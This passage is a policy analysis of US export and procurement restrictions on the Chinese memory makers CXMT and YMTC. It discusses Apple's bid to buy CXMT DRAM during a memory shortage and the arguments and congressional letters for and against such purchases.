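| Entity List (Commerce Department) | Exports to the company | Not on the list | On the list since December 2022 |
| 1260H list (Pentagon) | Pentagon purchases | On the list since January 2025 | On the list since January 2024 |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | Federal purchases of products containing the company's chips, from December 23, 2027 | Named in the law | Named in the law |

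The Entity List restricts what a foreign company can get from the United States. A supplier needs a license to send YMTC American machines or technology, but anyone may buy YMTC's chips. The Commerce Department could add CXMT to the list at short notice. In June 2026 CXMT was among the Chinese companies awaiting action, and a government committee had approved listings that Commerce had not published, according to a Reuters report in MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Commerce had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, while officials weighed the risk to trade with China.

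*The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) points out that even a listing would not by itself ban American companies from buying CXMT's chips. It could still do CXMT a lot of damage by cutting off the American tools its fabs rely on. Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM maker, stopped production within five months of its listing in 2018. YMTC, however, has kept expanding since its own listing by relying more on Chinese suppliers.

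The 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military or defense industry. Being listed does not prohibit commercial deals with a company, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026). But since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from buying directly from listed companies, and the law firm warns that the restriction may also affect contractors' supply chains.

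On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon announced a new version of this list without CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew it. The version that the Department of Defense (2026) published on June 10 still included both companies, which was the only notable difference, according to DLA Piper (2026). CXMT has since sued, complaining that the Pentagon never adequately explained the reversal, Pan and Dey reported for Reuters. YMTC had already sued in December 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Maker YMTC Sues US Defense Department Over Military Designation* (2025). In May, the Pentagon told the court it had "substantial" evidence against YMTC, whose products it said have military uses, according to Lyskawa's *DOD Says Chipmaker Belongs On Chinese Military List* (2026).

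Such lawsuits sometimes succeed. On August 7 a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug services company, after finding factual flaws in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The lidar maker Hesai lost a similar case in 2025.

Of these rules, only Section 5949 depends on which chips are inside a product. It covers products containing chips from CXMT, YMTC or the Chinese logic chipmaker SMIC, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) proposes the detailed purchasing rules, and there are limited exceptions.

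Suppose an American company wants to put a standard CXMT chip in a phone:

- **A phone sold in China:** the company may do this.
- **A phone sold to the US public:** it may do this too, now and after December 2027.
- **A phone sold to a federal agency:** a civilian agency may still buy the phone today, but generally not from December 23, 2027. The Pentagon's own restrictions may already cause problems for a contractor.

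The answers are the same for YMTC's flash memory, even though YMTC is on the Entity List. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) says they change if the buyer wants a customized chip, because the buyer needs a license before it can share product information with either manufacturer.

Section 5949 could affect many more phones than the government buys. A company that sells the same model to agencies and to the public would have to make a separate version for agencies or keep Chinese memory out of every unit. Many would probably choose the second option because it is simpler. The same is true of routers and laptops, which some of the coalition's members sell or supply.

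### Apple's request

Apple could therefore have bought standard CXMT chips without asking for permission. TechCentral.ie's *Apple turns to Trump for permission to buy memory chips* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that Apple had approached the administration anyway. According to Stanciuc, Apple wanted an assurance that Commerce would not add CXMT to the Entity List.

A company that spends months certifying CXMT's chips could lose that work if Washington restricts CXMT, as happened to Apple with YMTC. In 2022 Apple spent months certifying YMTC's flash memory for iPhones sold in China, and considered eventually buying up to 40% of the flash for all iPhones from YMTC. Apple froze the plan after Washington put YMTC on a list of companies whose business US officials could not verify, according to MacRumors' *Apple Freezes Plan to Buy Memory Chips From China's YMTC* (2022).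 Washington added YMTC to the Entity List two months later.

This time Apple proposed using Chinese memory only in devices for the Chinese market, which would free its other suppliers' chips for the United States, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Buy Memory Chips From Chinese Makers* (2026). By August Apple was testing CXMT's chips for iPhones and MacBooks. It might have to redesign parts of those products to use standard chips, according to *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026). Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, suggested this would be a small obstacle, saying "there isn't a lot of customization" in the memory Apple uses.

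HP and Acer have gone further and already ship laptops with CXMT memory to customers outside the United States, according to The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China*.

### The case for buying

The most detailed argument for buying is ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, which recommends allowing CXMT's chips in products for the Chinese market. It mainly argues that once an American company has qualified the chips, it can threaten to buy them, so Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron may offer it better terms even if it never places an order. ChinaTalk estimates very roughly that this could reduce coming price increases by 5 to 15%.

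Threatening to buy from CXMT would help Apple negotiate with Samsung only if CXMT had chips to sell at an attractive price. CXMT recently raised prices for its existing customers and in some cases charges more than its global competitors, according to the *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers* (2026) from Senator Schumer's office. Samsung therefore has little reason to give Apple a discount now. It may have more reason in 2028, if prices are falling and CXMT is looking for customers.

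Investors took the possibility of Chinese competition seriously. When reports in August suggested that the administration might let Apple buy Chinese memory chips, Micron's shares fell 7% and the flash maker SanDisk's fell 9%, according to Borecraft's *Asia supply chain digest, Aug 26, 2026* (2026). But share prices reflect profits expected over many years, so these falls are weak evidence of where memory prices will be in 2027.

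ChinaTalk also expects CXMT's new capacity to go mainly to conventional DRAM, while the big three build mostly for HBM. This is a better argument for the coalition's members, who need conventional DRAM.

A more speculative argument is that foreign orders would distract CXMT from HBM, which China needs for its own AI processors. By ChinaTalk's rough figures, HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM once about 60% of the stacks work, and CXMT may not get past 40% before the end of 2026. Until then, it could earn more by selling ordinary DRAM abroad than by making HBM. But CXMT can already sell all its ordinary DRAM at high prices in China, so an order from Apple would hardly change its incentive to make HBM.

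### Whether CXMT has chips to spare

Buying from CXMT would bring quick relief only if the company had spare output, and it seems to have almost none. ChinaTalk and Akhter disagree about whether Americans should buy from CXMT, but both say that Chinese customers already take everything it makes. According to The Wire China, 97% of its 2025 revenue came from mainland China and Hong Kong. Zafar (2026) writes in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse* that even if Washington approved Apple's plan, CXMT would first supply Chinese phone makers, which are short of DRAM themselves.

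Apple's order would be large for CXMT. If Apple sells 45 million iPhones a year in China with 12 gigabytes of DRAM each, those phones need 0.54 exabytes a year. If CXMT's share of the world's annual DRAM output of 40 exabytes is about the same as its 9% share of revenue, it makes 3.6 exabytes a year. Apple would need 15% of that for those iPhones alone.

CXMT could supply Apple with those chips by diverting them from another customer. Suppose Xiaomi loses 10 units of memory to Apple. Apple then needs 10 fewer from Samsung, but Xiaomi needs 10 more, and the two companies are soon bidding for the same chips. Apple would be better off, but a small American router maker would be in roughly the same position as before. CXMT's chips are already part of the world's supply, so letting Americans buy them does not increase it. ChinaTalk's "naive" calculation that access to CXMT could raise commodity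 DRAM supply by over 25% treats those existing chips as additional supply.

CXMT's expansion helps American buyers even if they never buy from CXMT. When Lenovo gets 10 more units from CXMT, it needs 10 fewer from the big three. CXMT's total output therefore matters much more to the coalition than whether Apple buys from it.

For this reason, putting CXMT on the Entity List could worsen the shortage more than letting Apple buy its chips could relieve it. If a listing cut CXMT's output by a fifth, the world would lose roughly 1.8% of its DRAM supply, about as much as the whole gap between supply and demand that TrendForce estimates for 2026. If buyers respond to price as weakly as in the earlier example, prices would have to rise by about 19% to offset the loss. The actual effect could be much smaller, as it was for YMTC, which kept growing after its listing, or larger, as it was for Fujian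 Jinhua.

Some members of the coalition could benefit directly from a Chinese supplier. If a carmaker's usual source of LPDDR4X is disappearing, CXMT might be the largest supplier left. The carmaker would still have to qualify the chip and compete with Chinese phone makers for it, but it needs far fewer chips than Apple and can pay much more for each.

### The case against buying

Representatives John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, argued against buying Chinese memory chips in a letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China published on July 16 (*Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). They asked Commerce to tighten the restrictions on YMTC and speed up a review of CXMT for the Entity List. They also asked the administration to bar American companies from buying either firm's memory for AI systems, data centers, federal computers or critical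 infrastructure, and to work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep the two companies out of allied supply chains.

No general ban existed when the committee urged Lutnick, in its headline, to "hold firm" on one. Even the lawmakers' proposed ban would not clearly cover an iPhone or a family laptop. It might well cover equipment for telephone and broadband networks, which often count as critical infrastructure, so it could affect the coalition's broadband members more than Apple.

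Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote that every purchase by an American company would "directly subsidize" the development of memory technology for China's military. That claim is hard to defend while the shortage lasts, because CXMT sells everything it makes, and an order from Apple increases its income only if Apple pays more than the Chinese customer it replaces. CXMT is also very profitable without American customers. It earned 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Akhter. The Wire China puts its sales for that quarter at $7.5 billion, so its margin was about 60%.

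The lawmakers also feared that lost sales would make Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron invest less in new fabs. That is unlikely for now, because other customers would immediately buy any chips Apple didn't.

Both objections become stronger once the shortage ends. Akhter, a lawyer at Microsoft writing in a personal capacity, argues that the real test for memory companies is a slump. Private investors would not fund CXMT at the start, so the city of Hefei did. The company survived losses, including $1.2 billion in 2024, of a kind that had bankrupted others. In the next slump, it could keep building while Micron has to cut back. If Apple and Dell had already approved its chips by then, it could take their orders when Micron needed them most.

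The timing is awkward for the United States, because prices may already be falling when Micron's second Idaho fab opens. Cheap Chinese memory would help router makers and their customers at first, but it would hurt them later if it drove out a competitor and the survivors raised prices, as happened to some extent after Qimonda and Elpida failed.

Akhter's interests are mixed, as the article acknowledges. Microsoft would gain from more memory of any kind, but keeping CXMT out removes a possible supplier. Four of the seven senators who wrote to Apple on July 29 have a more obvious local interest, because they represent Idaho, New York or Indiana, where Micron and SK Hynix are building plants.

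Those senators, who included Chuck Schumer and Jim Banks, did not think the chips would stay limited to Chinese devices. They wrote that once Apple has approved a chip, using it worldwide is "a single procurement decision away". They are right that current law would not prevent this. But Congress or the Commerce Department could make that limit binding, and section 5949 already gives Apple a reason to keep the chips out of phones it wants to sell to the government.

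Buying Chinese memory could also make US companies more dependent on China. Akhter lists cases in which China's government used Apple's reliance on the country. In 2024, for example, it ordered Apple to remove Western messaging apps from the Chinese app store, and Apple obeyed the same day. Using Chinese memory in phones sold in China would add little to this power, because Beijing could already stop Apple from selling phones there, but using it in phones and cars sold in the United States would give Beijing a new way to put pressure on the US.

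ChinaTalk argues that serious dependence on Chinese memory is unlikely. Export controls deny CXMT the EUV machines it needs to catch up, and China probably won't have its own before 2030, so buyers who want the best memory will keep going to the big three. This argument is much stronger for new iPhones than for cars, routers and medical equipment, which often use the older memory that CXMT makes well. ChinaTalk expects Nanya and Winbond to compete in those markets, but both are much smaller than CXMT.

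The danger of tampering seems smaller, at least for DRAM. A DRAM chip responds to requests from the processor and has no internet connection of its own, so it would be a poor tool for spying. A faulty or altered chip could still corrupt data. Solid-state drives are more concerning because they have their own processors and software and keep data for years. Neither congressional letter cites a case of tampering by CXMT or YMTC. Akhter considers the growth of a state-backed competitor a bigger threat than compromised hardware.

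Another risk is that American engineers would improve CXMT's manufacturing while helping it meet their companies' standards, and that CXMT would use what it learned to make better HBM. The license requirement limits how much the engineers can share. ChinaTalk expects Apple's help to make only a modest difference because CXMT already works with demanding Chinese customers.

### What the administration has decided

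Lutnick rejected Apple's idea on August 14, telling The Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor of that" and had told Apple so plainly. He did not announce a rule. Stanciuc notes that Commerce has no obvious way to block a purchase of standard chips, because Apple would not need a license.

Ten days later there were reports that the administration might approve the purchases after President Xi Jinping's visit in September. Evans (2026), in *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory*, traced one of these reports to a single social media post. According to Borecraft, DigiTimes also cited sources who thought Washington might relent after the summit on September 24. No approval appears to have become public by early December, and Commerce does not appear to have put CXMT on the Entity List.

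American companies that want conventional DRAM have to weigh short-term needs against longer-term considerations, according to *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, an analysis of the risks that CSIS published on November 19 (Williams, 2026). The government's indecision makes that choice harder. Marcus Chen of the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide told The Wire China that the threat of new export controls could deter American companies from long-term deals with CXMT and YMTC, even though many customers will currently take any memory they can get. Without a long-term deal, an American buyer has little hope of getting memory ahead of the Chinese companies that already have one.
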